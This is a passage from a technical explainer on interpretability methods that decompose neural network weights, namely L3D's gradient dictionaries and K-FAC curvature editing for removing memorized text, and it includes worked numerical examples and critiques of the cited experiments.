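| (0, 1) | any other output | (0, 1) | 1% |
| all remaining pairs | | (0, 0) | 74% |

Two subnetworks, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct all of these gradients exactly with at most one active per example.

The diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 can also reconstruct every gradient, but only if both are active. If L3D can keep only one, the best approximation to (1, 0) is (½, ½), which has a relative error of 71%. Reconstruction alone would therefore allow any two independent directions, while sparsity makes the dictionary align with the two mechanisms.

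Gradients along w₂ are rare but as large as those along w₁, so averaging does not dilute them as it does in the population curvature. Their rarity still makes w₂ harder to learn, because only about 27% of batches of 32 pairs contain one. If the dictionary had room for only one subnetwork, w₁ would be the best choice.

The choice of k matters even here, because about 13% of the coefficients in a typical batch are nonzero, so k = 0.1 would often discard some that are needed for reconstruction.

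### Keeping subnetworks low-rank

A subnetwork stored in full takes as much memory as all the weights it covers. Bushnaq and colleagues also give this memory use as the reason for not learning whole parameter vectors in their mask-based method. If L3D stored its subnetworks in full, it would need two such vectors for each one, one in V_in and one in V_out.

To reduce the cost, Chrisman and colleagues use a Tucker decomposition, which builds a large array from a small core array and one thin matrix per dimension. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, each subnetwork's piece is

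P = A G Bᵀ,

where A is m × r, G is r × r, and B is n × r. The rank of P is then at most r, so it reads at most r directions from the layer's input and writes at most r directions to its output. For a 250 × 250 weight matrix, a full piece has 62,500 entries. The factors have 13,125 entries at rank 25 and only 501 at rank 1.

The factors also save computation. The encoder multiplies each entry of P by the matching entry of the gradient M and adds up the results. It can get the same number without building P by doing the same with G and AᵀMB, which are both only r × r. The Tucker form also works for the filters of an image network, which are four-dimensional arrays rather than matrices.

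Each subnetwork has one piece for every weight matrix and bias that L3D decomposes, and a single coefficient scales all the pieces. A subnetwork can therefore span several layers, such as the weights that encode a feature and the weights that decode it. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so joining subcomponents across layers requires a separate clustering step.

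Chrisman and colleagues also expect mechanisms themselves to have low rank, because a mechanism that is active on few inputs should process fewer features than the whole network. The low rank of the gradients gives some support for using low-rank directions. Each weight's derivative is an activation times a backpropagated derivative, so the gradient for a matrix that the network applies once per example has rank one. A language model applies each matrix at every position in a text, so the gradient's rank is at most 16 for the 16-token texts used with L3D.

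This makes low-rank pieces suitable for reconstructing gradients, but it would be true whether or not the mechanisms had low rank. Chrisman and colleagues describe their choice of ranks as somewhat arbitrary. For the language model, they set the ranks to about a tenth of each matrix's dimensions.

### Measuring and changing behavior

To find out which examples a subnetwork matters for, Chrisman and colleagues calculate an impact score. For subnetwork k, input x and reference y, the score is the absolute value of the encoder's coefficient:

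I(x, y, k) = |(V_in ∇D)ₖ|.

They average this over many references to get a single score for the input. Taking the absolute value first prevents references on opposite sides of the output from canceling each other out. The score leaves out the selection step, so it doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch. For the language model and image classifier, they scored 10,000 new examples with ten references each and looked at the highest-scoring examples to guess what each subnetwork does.

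The impact score reflects how unusual an output is as well as how much the network relies on the subnetwork. In the two-weight model, the output for (0, 1) depends entirely on w₂, and the output for (1, 0) depends entirely on w₁. The input (0, 1) scores 0.99 for the subnetwork along w₂ because 99% of references differ from its output, but (1, 0) scores only 0.5 for the subnetwork along w₁ because half of the references match its output.

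To test a subnetwork v, Chrisman and colleagues move the weights along it:

f(x, W₀ + δv).

Since v has length 1, δ is the distance moved, and it can be positive or negative. If v captures a separate mechanism, the change should strongly affect the examples with high impact scores and barely affect the others. The output values that change fastest with δ at δ = 0 show what the subnetwork does to a particular example. In a language model, these are the words whose scores the subnetwork raises or lowers most.

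### Subnetworks and the original weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that L3D reconstructs gradients instead of weights. Its subnetworks therefore need not sum to W₀, unlike the parts in mask-based methods. In the two-weight model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to the weights only because both weights are 1. If w₂ were 5, the gradient along it would be longer but point the same way, and L3D would learn the same unit vector. The subnetworks therefore don't show how far to move the weights to switch a mechanism off. In this model, the right δ for w₂ would be −1 if w₂ were 1 and −5 if it were 5.

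The sign of a subnetwork is also arbitrary. If v and its row of V_in both change sign, the reconstruction stays the same, so L3D is as likely to find −v as v. Rosser had the same difficulty with dictionary directions and tried both adding and subtracting each one. A direction associated with writing code had the opposite effect to that expected under the usual sign convention.

A subnetwork can include weights the network doesn't use. Suppose the two-weight model also has a connection from x₂ to the first output, and training has left it at zero. On the input (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0), the output would move closer to the reference if w₂ decreased, which lowers the second output, or if the unused connection increased, which raises the first. The gradient entries for these weights are equal in size, at 1 for w₂ and −1 for the unused connection. Half of all references have this effect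 on this input, so a single subnetwork that fits all the input's gradients would include the unused connection. L3D finds directions in which changing the weights changes the output, even if the weights are currently zero in those directions.

### The assumptions behind L3D

Chrisman and colleagues state two assumptions behind L3D. The first is that each example depends on only a few directions in parameter space, and the second is that gradients at the trained weights predict the effects of larger changes to those weights.

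The paper's argument for sparsity starts from degeneracy. A parameter direction that is free on the whole dataset is also free on any subset of it, and more directions may be free on a subset because the network does not use every mechanism there. The claim that there are many such extra directions is a hypothesis, not a result from singular learning theory.

The gradients are a test of the hypothesis only if the dictionary is small. Any single gradient can be reconstructed from one direction, its own, so a dictionary with an entry for every pair would always give sparse reconstructions. A low reconstruction loss is informative when there are far fewer subnetworks than examples, because different examples must then share directions.

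The assumption about larger changes can fail when a network saturates. Suppose an output is σ(20w), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At w = 1 the output is almost exactly 1 and its slope is about 0.00000004, so L3D would have almost no gradient to learn from, even though setting w to 0 would halve the output.

Chrisman and colleagues give evidence from activations that such failures aren't typical. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate how the output would change if an activation took the value it has on another input, and researchers have used it successfully to find important activations. Steering vectors are differences between the activations on paired inputs. Adding one to a model's activations can guide its behavior, even when the vector is scaled up beyond the original difference.

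Later measurements make attribution patching look less dependable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the method's estimates with the true effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. It was 15% to 22% when they swapped names in a sentence, and 42% to 69% on factual questions in which they replaced one token with a random one. In one case, an attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

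Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the component. This is relevant to L3D because a change to a weight also affects the output through later layers. Gradients often identify the right components, but their estimates of the effect of a large change can be far off.

Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local gradients work as well as they do because large models are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than their tasks require. The low-loss regions around their trained weights may then be wide, so the weights can move further before a local estimate becomes inaccurate. They warn that a future training method might not produce such networks. It might also pack mechanisms so tightly that few directions remain free on any one example, which would undermine the sparsity assumption as well.

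They also hope that random references will average out irregularities in the loss landscape, but the formula ∇D = Jᵀe gives little reason to expect this. Changing the reference changes e but not J, which depends only on the input and the trained weights. So L3D never measures how the network responds at other weights, however many references it uses.

More direct evidence comes from Rosser, who moved the weights a substantial distance along five directions from a dictionary of 500, learned from the 2.2 million weights trained when fine-tuning a language model. Moving along one direction raised the share of answers containing bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving the opposite way reduced it to zero. Another direction could cut the use of numbered lists from 58% to 8% but barely increase it, and large steps along a third made the model incoherent. These results show that a direction learned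 from local gradients can keep its effect over a long distance. However, Rosser detected these behaviors by matching text patterns, which would miss many other changes in the answers.

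## What has L3D recovered in toy and real networks?

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy networks and on single blocks of a language model and an image classifier. They designed the toy tasks so that they knew which mechanisms to expect, and L3D found a subnetwork for each one. Nobody knows the mechanisms of the two real models, so the researchers could only judge whether each subnetwork from those models seemed to have a recognizable purpose.

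### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Each toy network performs several computations at once, but most of its inputs are zero on any one example, so only a few computations matter. The decompositions cover all the weights and biases. The errors in the table are reconstruction losses as percentages.

| Task | Network | Subnetworks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the inputs | 5 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 5 of rank 1 | 19% |
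| Add up the inputs with different coefficients | 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | 10 of rank 1 | 6.4% |
| The same, with inputs active in groups | 30 inputs in groups of 5 | 8 of rank 3 | Nearly the same at ranks 1 and 5 |
| Square each input | 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5 of rank 2 | 32% |

The first network is the standard model of superposition described earlier. Each subnetwork contains the weights that encode and decode one feature, and its encoding direction is almost exactly parallel to the network's own direction for that feature. Chrisman and colleagues relate the 19% error to interference between features that are active on the same example. They expect less interference in larger networks, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The second network's lower error fits this expectation. *Stochastic Parameter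 Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, a mask-based method that also finds the five features in a network of the same design.

The second network tests circuit superposition, in which mechanisms share weights. Each of its ten outputs is a sum of the ten inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient that Chrisman and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 3. The weights leading to any one output therefore help store the coefficients for all ten inputs. L3D still found one subnetwork per input. To check the coefficients, Chrisman and colleagues found the largest column in each subnetwork's decoding weights and multiplied the weights along the path through it. Up to a scaling factor, the results matched the true coefficients with an r² of 0.92. The scaling factor arises because every subnetwork has length 1.

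This match is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems. Suppose one input is active and the reference output is close to zero, which is common when inputs are sparse. In the formula ∇D = Jᵀe, e is then proportional to the network's output, which is that input's coefficients times its value. The gradient for the weights leading to each output is therefore proportional to the right coefficient. The result confirms that each subnetwork isolates one input's contribution, but L3D may have learned the coefficients from the outputs instead of the weights.

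In the third network, the five inputs in a group are always active or inactive together, so there should be six mechanisms, each of rank 5. Chrisman and colleagues allowed eight subnetworks because training without spares often got stuck at a poor solution. Six matched the six groups, and the other two were "dead", meaning L3D never selected them in the last pass through the data. Subnetworks of rank 1 reconstructed the gradients almost as well as subnetworks of rank 5. One likely reason is that the gradient for each weight matrix in a network like this has rank 1, whatever the rank of the mechanism. L3D can therefore show which inputs belong together without revealing the rank of the mechanism that handles them.

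The fourth network squares its inputs using GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so its output depends on the weights in a more complicated way. Each subnetwork corresponded to the path from one input to its square, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute most of this error to setting k to 0.1, which lets L3D use an average of only half a subnetwork per example. But the first toy network had the same k and number of subnetworks, and its error was 19%, so k can't explain the whole difference.

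They also decomposed this network into 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank 1. With only three, each subnetwork still matched a single input, and two inputs had no subnetwork. This suggests that L3D leaves mechanisms out instead of blending them when it has too few subnetworks. The error fell as the number of subnetworks rose, although a few more of them were dead. Because k is a fraction of the subnetworks, going from 5 to 15 also raised the average number that L3D could use per example from 0.5 to 1.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the error fell because there were more subnetworks or because L3D could use more of them per example.

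The inputs in all these tests are very sparse, which makes the mechanisms easier for L3D to separate. If each input is active in 5% of examples, as the sparsity setting of 0.05 suggests, then in tests with five inputs, about 90% of the examples with any active input have only one. Many gradients therefore largely reflect a single mechanism before L3D is applied. A language model probably uses many mechanisms to predict each word, so separating them should be much harder.

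### Moving the weights along a subnetwork

Chrisman and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs, moved the weights along each subnetwork in turn, and measured how much the outputs changed. They did this because finding directions that match the known mechanisms doesn't show what happens when the weights move along them.

In the first toy network, moving the weights along a subnetwork mainly changed the output for that subnetwork's feature, with a small effect on inputs whose encodings overlap with the feature's. Moving far enough in the right direction stopped the network from computing the feature altogether, but this takes a large step. For example, if a feature's encoding and decoding weights each have length 1, removing both means moving a distance of √2 (about 1.4), the full length of the mechanism.

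The squaring network is a better test of whether local gradients predict the effects of large changes. There too, moving the weights along a subnetwork effectively changed only the output that depends on it. Larger steps also changed other outputs, but far less than the intended one. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along two subnetworks at once, each output responded mostly to its own subnetwork.

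They note that switching off a computation is harder in networks like this one. A subnetwork is a straight line through parameter space, and that line may never reach a setting where the network computes four of the squares but not the fifth.

These interventions are the best evidence for L3D because the researchers knew which outputs should change. They plot the results over a range of step sizes but don't give a single number for selectivity. They also don't compare the subnetworks with simpler directions, such as the raw gradient of a single example, which might be almost as selective as a learned subnetwork when only one input is active.

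### A language model and an image classifier

The language model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed a single attention block to save memory and time. They chose attention because sparse dictionary learning has had trouble extracting features from it, and they wanted a block near the middle because subnetworks there would be less likely to correspond simply to the current or next word. The paper's text and appendix give different numbers for the decomposed block, both in this model and in the image classifier.

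L3D learned 100 subnetworks, all of which stayed in use. The reconstruction error was 40%, which leaves 16% of the gradients' squared length unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that 100 subnetworks may have been too few.

Many subnetworks have a clear theme. The top five examples for subnetwork 59 all end with "Thank", and the word it affects most is "you". Subnetwork 71 responds to phrases such as "Lily and", and mostly affects names such as "Ben" and "Tom". Others, such as subnetwork 76, are harder to describe. L3D used subnetwork 76 on 41% of inputs, and its top examples are mostly sentences about playing, followed by common words such as "and" or "with".

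Chrisman and colleagues say they cherry-picked the ten subnetworks in the main text, but they list all 100 in the appendix. They find most of the 100 interpretable, with subnetworks for word pairs, grammar, and subjects mentioned earlier in a sentence. But the top examples for subnetwork 53 lead to words as different as "Hello", "fun" and "night". Subnetworks 8, 63 and 65 all have top examples that end with a form of "do", and all three mainly affect the word "not". L3D may have split one mechanism into three, or the block may have three mechanisms with the same result, and the top examples aren't enough to tell which.

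Top examples also show only the strongest responses. L3D used subnetwork 65 on 24% of inputs, so five sentences that continue with "not" may not represent what the subnetwork usually does.

In these themes, L3D could also be grouping examples by the next word partly because their outputs are similar, rather than because they share a mechanism. With KL divergence, e depends on the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the reference probabilities. Two examples on which the model confidently predicts "you" will therefore have a similar e, which makes their gradients more alike even if the model reached the prediction in different ways.

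Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed a middle block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional image classifier. They again learned 100 subnetworks, using images from CIFAR-100, whose categories differ from those the network predicts. The decomposition fit the gradients better than the language model's did, with an error of 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were dead and many of the others were harder to interpret.

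A few of the image subnetworks are very specific. Subnetwork 2, which L3D used on 1% of images, mainly affects the scores for killer whales and grey whales. Subnetwork 13, which it used on 2%, mainly affects the scores for folding chairs. L3D used subnetwork 15 on 59% of images, and the categories it affects most include a fox, a cradle, a gorilla and a tropical fish. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that some subnetworks detect shapes that people don't notice when they look at whole images. They suggest testing this by tracing which pixels matter.

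The L3D paper describes its results on both models as primarily qualitative, obtained with minimal computing power and little tuning. It reports no experiments that moved the weights of either model, so nobody has tested whether these subnetworks are as selective as those in the toy networks. It also includes no comparison with random directions, whereas in the NPEFF study human raters compared the top examples for each component with random groups of examples. L3D can be run on layers of real models, but we don't yet know whether it finds their mechanisms.

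### Objections from L3D's authors

Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a circuit is any more informative than a feature if researchers can only describe its end results. Their language-model examples have this problem. Knowing that subnetwork 59 helps predict "you" after "Thank" doesn't explain how the attention block does it. A fuller explanation would include which earlier words the block attends to and what information it copies from them.

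None of the toy tasks can test their concern about circuits that matter for every output, because each expected mechanism is inactive on most examples.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a related method failing on this kind of circuit. In a toy network with 100 inputs, one weight matrix seems to act as a single rank-50 mechanism, whichever input is active. APD, an earlier mask-based method that, like L3D, keeps a preset number of parts (k), split the matrix into about 100 parts that roughly matched the inputs. The paper attributes this to a poorly chosen k. L3D used the same k for every network, so it could make a similar mistake.

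Chrisman and colleagues also worry about non-convex directions, along which the loss curves too irregularly for local gradients to be a good guide. They suggest looking for these limitations in the part of the gradients that L3D can't reconstruct. But a low reconstruction error wouldn't rule them out, because L3D could miss a saturated mechanism entirely with almost no effect on the error. To find such mechanisms, researchers would have to make larger changes to the weights and measure the effects.

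Some of the other problems may be easier to fix. Chrisman and colleagues suggest choosing k and the ranks separately for each model, and adding a loss term that discourages dead subnetworks. They also propose fine-tuning a model by moving its weights only along chosen subnetworks. For instance, researchers could look for subnetworks involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, use training data to learn how far to move along each one, and compare the results with those from steering vectors. Chrisman and colleagues did not run this experiment.

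### Later work on dictionaries of gradients

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of L3D. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes L3D briefly but builds on SPD. The closest later evidence comes from two 2026 studies that decompose other kinds of gradients.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of outputs in much the same way as L3D. They study diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise and can produce many different images from the same prompt. They take two of these images, add noise to the first, and calculate how the numbers representing the prompt should change for the model to turn the noisy image into something more like the second. This gives a gradient of the same form as in L3D, but it describes changes to the prompt's representation instead of the weights. They collect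 10,000 of these gradients and look for common directions using either principal components or a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers first tested L3D on a small model that draws squares, triangles and circles. The size, color and position of the shapes vary in known ways, so the researchers could work out which directions the gradients should span, provided the model had learned its task properly. L3D correctly estimated three dimensions for squares and four for triangles, but it estimated eight for circles instead of six. The recovered directions covered between 94% and 97% of the true space for every shape. But only 73% of what L3D recovered for circles belonged to that space, compared with about 95% for squares and triangles.

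This supports using random outputs as references in L3D, because gradients from random pairs contained nearly all the relevant directions. It doesn't show that sparsity picks out the right individual directions, since many different sets of directions span the same space.

Rosser's dictionary of training gradients, described in the previous section, gives a better idea of what individual directions look like in a larger model, Gemma-3 4B (about 4 billion parameters). Unlike L3D, Rosser's method uses the correct answers, so each gradient describes how to make the model better at one of 5,000 training examples. The directions therefore reflect what the model would learn from the examples, which may differ from the mechanisms it already uses.

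Rosser tested whether each of the 500 directions had a consistent meaning by measuring the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 examples. A value of 1 would mean that all the gradients point the same way. Only five directions scored above 0.5, and they corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic, and sorting items into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser considers most of the remaining 457 to be noise or overly broad mixtures.

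Some themes appeared more than once, as "not" did among the L3D subnetworks. Among the 50 highest-scoring directions, three were related to grammar correction and five to writing code.

The results also depended heavily on the strength of the sparsity penalty. With a weak penalty, a typical direction was active on about half of the training examples and blended unrelated patterns. With a penalty ten times stronger, a typical direction was active on about 100 examples. When Rosser increased the penalty tenfold again, no direction was active.

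A high similarity score did not mean that a direction was good at changing the model's behavior. The direction for bulleted lists scored only 0.103 but had the largest effect of the five that Rosser tested. The yes-or-no direction scored 0.647 but could raise the share of yes-or-no answers only from 39% to 51%. It was much better at suppressing them, reducing the share to zero.

The bulleted-list result also raises doubts about selectivity. About 60 of the 100 test questions invited a list, and about 40 were neutral. If the reported 94% rate covers all 100 questions, the model must have used bullets in at least 34 of the neutral answers. An effect this broad is useful for steering a model, but the standard in L3D's toy experiments is stricter, because moving along a direction should change only the examples that already depend on it.

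One direction also shows that top examples can mislead. Its top examples suggested that it made the model ask for missing information when a request was incomplete. Moving the weights one way reduced the frequency of this behavior from 50% to zero, but the model then just replied "Okay." Moving them the other way made the model wordier and raised the frequency by only 5 percentage points. Rosser suspects that the direction partly controls answer length.

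## How does K-FAC sort the parts of a weight matrix by curvature?

Merullo and colleagues average curvature over a large sample of data, whereas L3D works with the gradients of individual examples. They split each weight matrix into parts and sort the parts from highest to lowest curvature. They expect shared computation near the top of this order and memorization near the bottom. They estimate the curvature with K-FAC, an approximation of the Fisher matrix that Martens and Grosse developed to speed up training. Merullo and colleagues believe they are the first to use K-FAC to study memorization.

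### Two small matrices in place of a large one

A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into an output vector s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product gaᵀ.

The Fisher matrix averages products of these derivatives. Its entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC splits this average in two:

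E[gᵢgₖ aⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ].

The first factor is an entry of the matrix G = E[ggᵀ], and the second is an entry of A = E[aaᵀ]. For the whole weight matrix, this gives

F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where the Kronecker product ⊗ contains every product of an entry of G and an entry of A. The savings are large. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its part of the Fisher has about 1.9 quadrillion entries. G and A have 137 million between them.

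The split is exact if the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent. In a real network they usually aren't, because both depend on the same text. Suppose an input is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, while the gradient at an output is 1 or −1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. K-FAC gives the weight between them a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true curvature is 0.5 if the two halves are the same tokens and 0 if they don't overlap.

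The gradient g also depends on the label, which Merullo and colleagues draw from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher requires. Suppose a model chooses between two next words and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the model's score for the correct word is 0.1 if the label is that word and −0.9 if it is the other. Over many sampled labels, the average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the label were always the correct word, the average would be 0.01, which is nine times too small.

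The method doesn't need labeled data because the model supplies the labels. Implementations usually draw only one label per input to save time, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists this as another possible source of error.

Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, and to vision transformers, which classify images. They decomposed matrices in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. In OLMo-2, each block has gate and up projections, which take the block's input, and a down projection, which produces its output. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens from the training mixture through the model and averaged aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all positions. This treats positions as separate examples, so it leaves out products between different positions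 in the same text. For the vision transformers, they used 10,000 training images and only the position whose output is used to classify the image.

### Curvature components

G and A are both symmetric, so each has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. G has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and A has eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …. The v's are the principal components of the layer's inputs and the u's are those of the output gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean.

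The outer product of one eigenvector of each kind is a matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ with the same shape as W, called a curvature component. It has rank one, because its output always lies along uᵢ and depends only on the input's component along vⱼ.

To find its curvature, move W a small distance t along it. The layer's output changes by t(vⱼ·a)uᵢ, so the loss changes by about t(uᵢ·g)(vⱼ·a). The Fisher curvature is the average square of this slope:

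E[(uᵢ·g)²(vⱼ·a)²] ≈ E[(uᵢ·g)²] · E[(vⱼ·a)²] = λᵢμⱼ.

The approximation in the middle is again the K-FAC split. The components uᵢvⱼᵀ are also exact eigenvectors of G ⊗ A, because applying G ⊗ A to a matrix V gives GVA, which equals λᵢμⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ when V = uᵢvⱼᵀ. Eigendecomposing the two smaller matrices, G and A, therefore gives the eigendecomposition of G ⊗ A.

A matrix with p outputs and q inputs has pq components, as many as it has weights, and they are all perpendicular. W is always a weighted sum of these components, which is not true of L3D's subnetworks. Like all eigenvectors, though, the components can't match mechanisms in superposition one-to-one, and each is limited to a single matrix.

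### The edit

Merullo and colleagues remove the flattest components and keep the rest. For each matrix they edit, the procedure is:

1. Estimate G and A, and find their eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. Write W in the new basis as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the amount of component uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
3. Give each component a curvature mass of λᵢμⱼ. The total mass is the sum of the λ's times the sum of the μ's.
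4. Keep components in order of mass, starting with the largest, until the kept mass meets or exceeds a chosen fraction ρ of the total.
5. Set all other coefficients to zero and transform back: W′ = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ. M has a 1 for each component kept and a 0 for each one removed, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

Goodfire compares the method to principal component analysis, except that the method chooses directions by their influence on the loss instead of their variance in the data.

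For example, let G have eigenvalues 4 and 1, let A have eigenvalues 9 and 1, and let

C = [[2, 3], [1, 5]].

The table lists the four components in order of mass. The last column is explained below.

| Component | Coefficient | Curvature mass | Pruning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 2 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 72 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 18 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 12.5 |

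The total mass is 50. With ρ = 0.6, the edit has to keep a mass of at least 30, and the first component alone is enough. With ρ = 0.9, it has to keep at least 45, which is exactly the mass of the first two components. The coefficients then become [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. The edited matrix keeps 90% of the curvature mass but 13% of the squared length of the original weights (5 out of 39), because the two flattest components had the largest coefficients.

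The edit selects pairs of eigenvectors instead of dropping whole eigenvectors. With ρ = 0.95, it would remove only u₂v₂ᵀ, leaving [[2, 3], [1, 0]], which still has rank two. Merullo and colleagues report that their edited matrices keep full rank. The alternative they tested, removing a matrix's smallest singular values, always lowers the rank.

In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers used a threshold of ρ = 0.6 for the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. In the vision transformers, they used ρ = 0.75 for both MLP projections in the first and last layers. Computing the components requires no examples of memorized text, but the researchers used known memorized passages to choose the layers and ρ, after trying thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and combinations of up to three layers.

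### Curvature mass and the pruning score

Curvature mass ignores how much of a component the network actually contains. It measures how fast the loss rises per unit of movement along the component, but removing a component moves the weights by the full size of its coefficient. Under K-FAC, the estimated rise in loss from changing the coefficients by ΔCᵢⱼ is

½ Σ λᵢμⱼ(ΔCᵢⱼ)².

Removing a single component therefore increases the loss by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Le Cun and colleagues used the same score to prune individual weights, with the Hessian's diagonal entry where this formula has the component's mass, λᵢμⱼ. Hassibi and Stork's refinement corrects for coupling between weights, but K-FAC's approximation has no coupling between components, so both methods give the same score here.

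In the example, the pruning score ranks the components differently from curvature mass. The component with the second-largest mass has the lowest score because its coefficient is only 1. With ρ = 0.9, the edit removes the components that score 18 and 12.5, which raises the loss by an estimated 30.5. Removing the two components with the lowest scores would raise it by an estimated 17.

Engineers use this loss estimate to compress networks. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) looks for a compressed matrix that minimizes it, up to a constant factor. *LSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best approximation of any chosen rank, and cites two earlier pruning methods that used Kronecker factors, EigenDamage and LLM Surgeon. In the example, the best rank-one matrix raises the estimated loss by 4.3. The edit at ρ = 0.9 also leaves a rank-one matrix, but raises the estimated loss about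 seven times as much.

So the edit is not an efficient way to preserve the average loss, but that may suit its purpose of suppressing memorization. A network could need large coefficients to store a passage along directions that other inputs rarely use. The pruning score, λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², would tend to protect those components, while curvature mass, λᵢμⱼ, would not. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the edit, lists comparing the two scores among its goals but reports no results.

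Curvature mass also depends on the scale of the weights. If x₂ in the two-weight model becomes ten times larger and w₂ ten times smaller, the output stays the same. But the average curvature along w₂ rises from 0.01 to 1, so w₂ moves from below w₁ to above it in the ranking. The pruning score for w₂ stays at 0.005.

The same thing can happen in OLMo-2's MLP blocks. Multiplying one neuron's up-projection weights by ten and dividing its down-projection weights by ten leaves the block's output unchanged but reduces the curvature along the up-projection weights by a factor of 100. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different components at the bottom of the spectrum. This is a reason not to treat a component's rank as a property of the mechanism it belongs to.

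### Sharp on one example, flat on average

A direction that serves a memorized example can be sharp on that example but flat on average. Suppose, for example, that a direction has a curvature of 100 on one token in a million and 0 on all the others. Its average curvature is 0.0001. Another direction, which the network uses for shared computation, has a curvature of 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.5. The first direction's highest curvature is 100 times the second's, but its average is 5,000 times lower.

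We can extend the two-weight model to a full 2 × 2 weight matrix by adding the two missing connections with weights of zero. The two components that take x₁ as input then have a mass of 0.5 each, and the two that take x₂ have a mass of 0.01 each. With ρ = 0.9, the edit keeps the first two components and removes the other two, which deletes w₂ and the mechanism that depends on it. The calculation doesn't show whether w₂ stored a memorized fact or a general rule for a rare kind of input.

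As noted in the first section, averaging dilutes this curvature but doesn't cancel it. This matters for the edit because the total curvature over all directions is the same whether one sums it before or after averaging over examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 memorized tokens like the one above, each with its own perpendicular direction. The average curvatures of these directions add up to 1, twice that of the shared direction, so the shared direction has only a third of the total. An edit with exact curvatures and ρ = 0.6 would keep the shared direction, but it would also need 4,000 of the memorized directions to reach 60% of the total curvature.

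K-FAC changes this result because it averages squared inputs and squared gradients separately, which dilutes a rare direction twice. Suppose the curvature of 100 comes from a squared input of 10 and a squared gradient of 10, both on the same token and zero everywhere else. Each factor averages 0.00001, so K-FAC multiplies the two and gives the component a mass of 0.0000000001, a million times below its true average curvature. The mass of the shared direction falls only from 0.5 to 0.25 if its input and gradient are also active on the same tokens. With all 10,000 memorized tokens included, the shared direction has 69% of the total mass, so the edit with ρ = 0.6 keeps it and removes everything else.

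*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) makes the more general point that K-FAC can't represent weights that are rarely active and also rarely receive large gradients. The example is extreme, since real tokens don't each have private input and output directions. But it shows that K-FAC could separate memorization from shared computation better than the true curvature. If so, the method's success would be partly due to how rare the inputs and gradients are separately, not just to the shape of the loss.

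The argument also assumes that memorized tokens are sharp to begin with, which under the Fisher depends on how confident the model is. In the example of two possible next words, the curvature along the correct word's score is p(1 − p), where p is the word's probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A passage that a model recites with near certainty could therefore have little Fisher curvature even on its own tokens. Its directions would still be flat on average, but partly because the model is confident, not only because the passage is rare. Other confident predictions could also have little Fisher curvature, including those based on a general rule.

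Evidence from individual examples doesn't settle this. Two of the studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured how the loss curves when the input changes, not the weights. They consider this difference unimportant for their argument. Input curvature is also a limited sign of memorization. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that it tracked the overall level of memorization when averaged over the training set, but did not reflect how many copies the model made of a particular training image.

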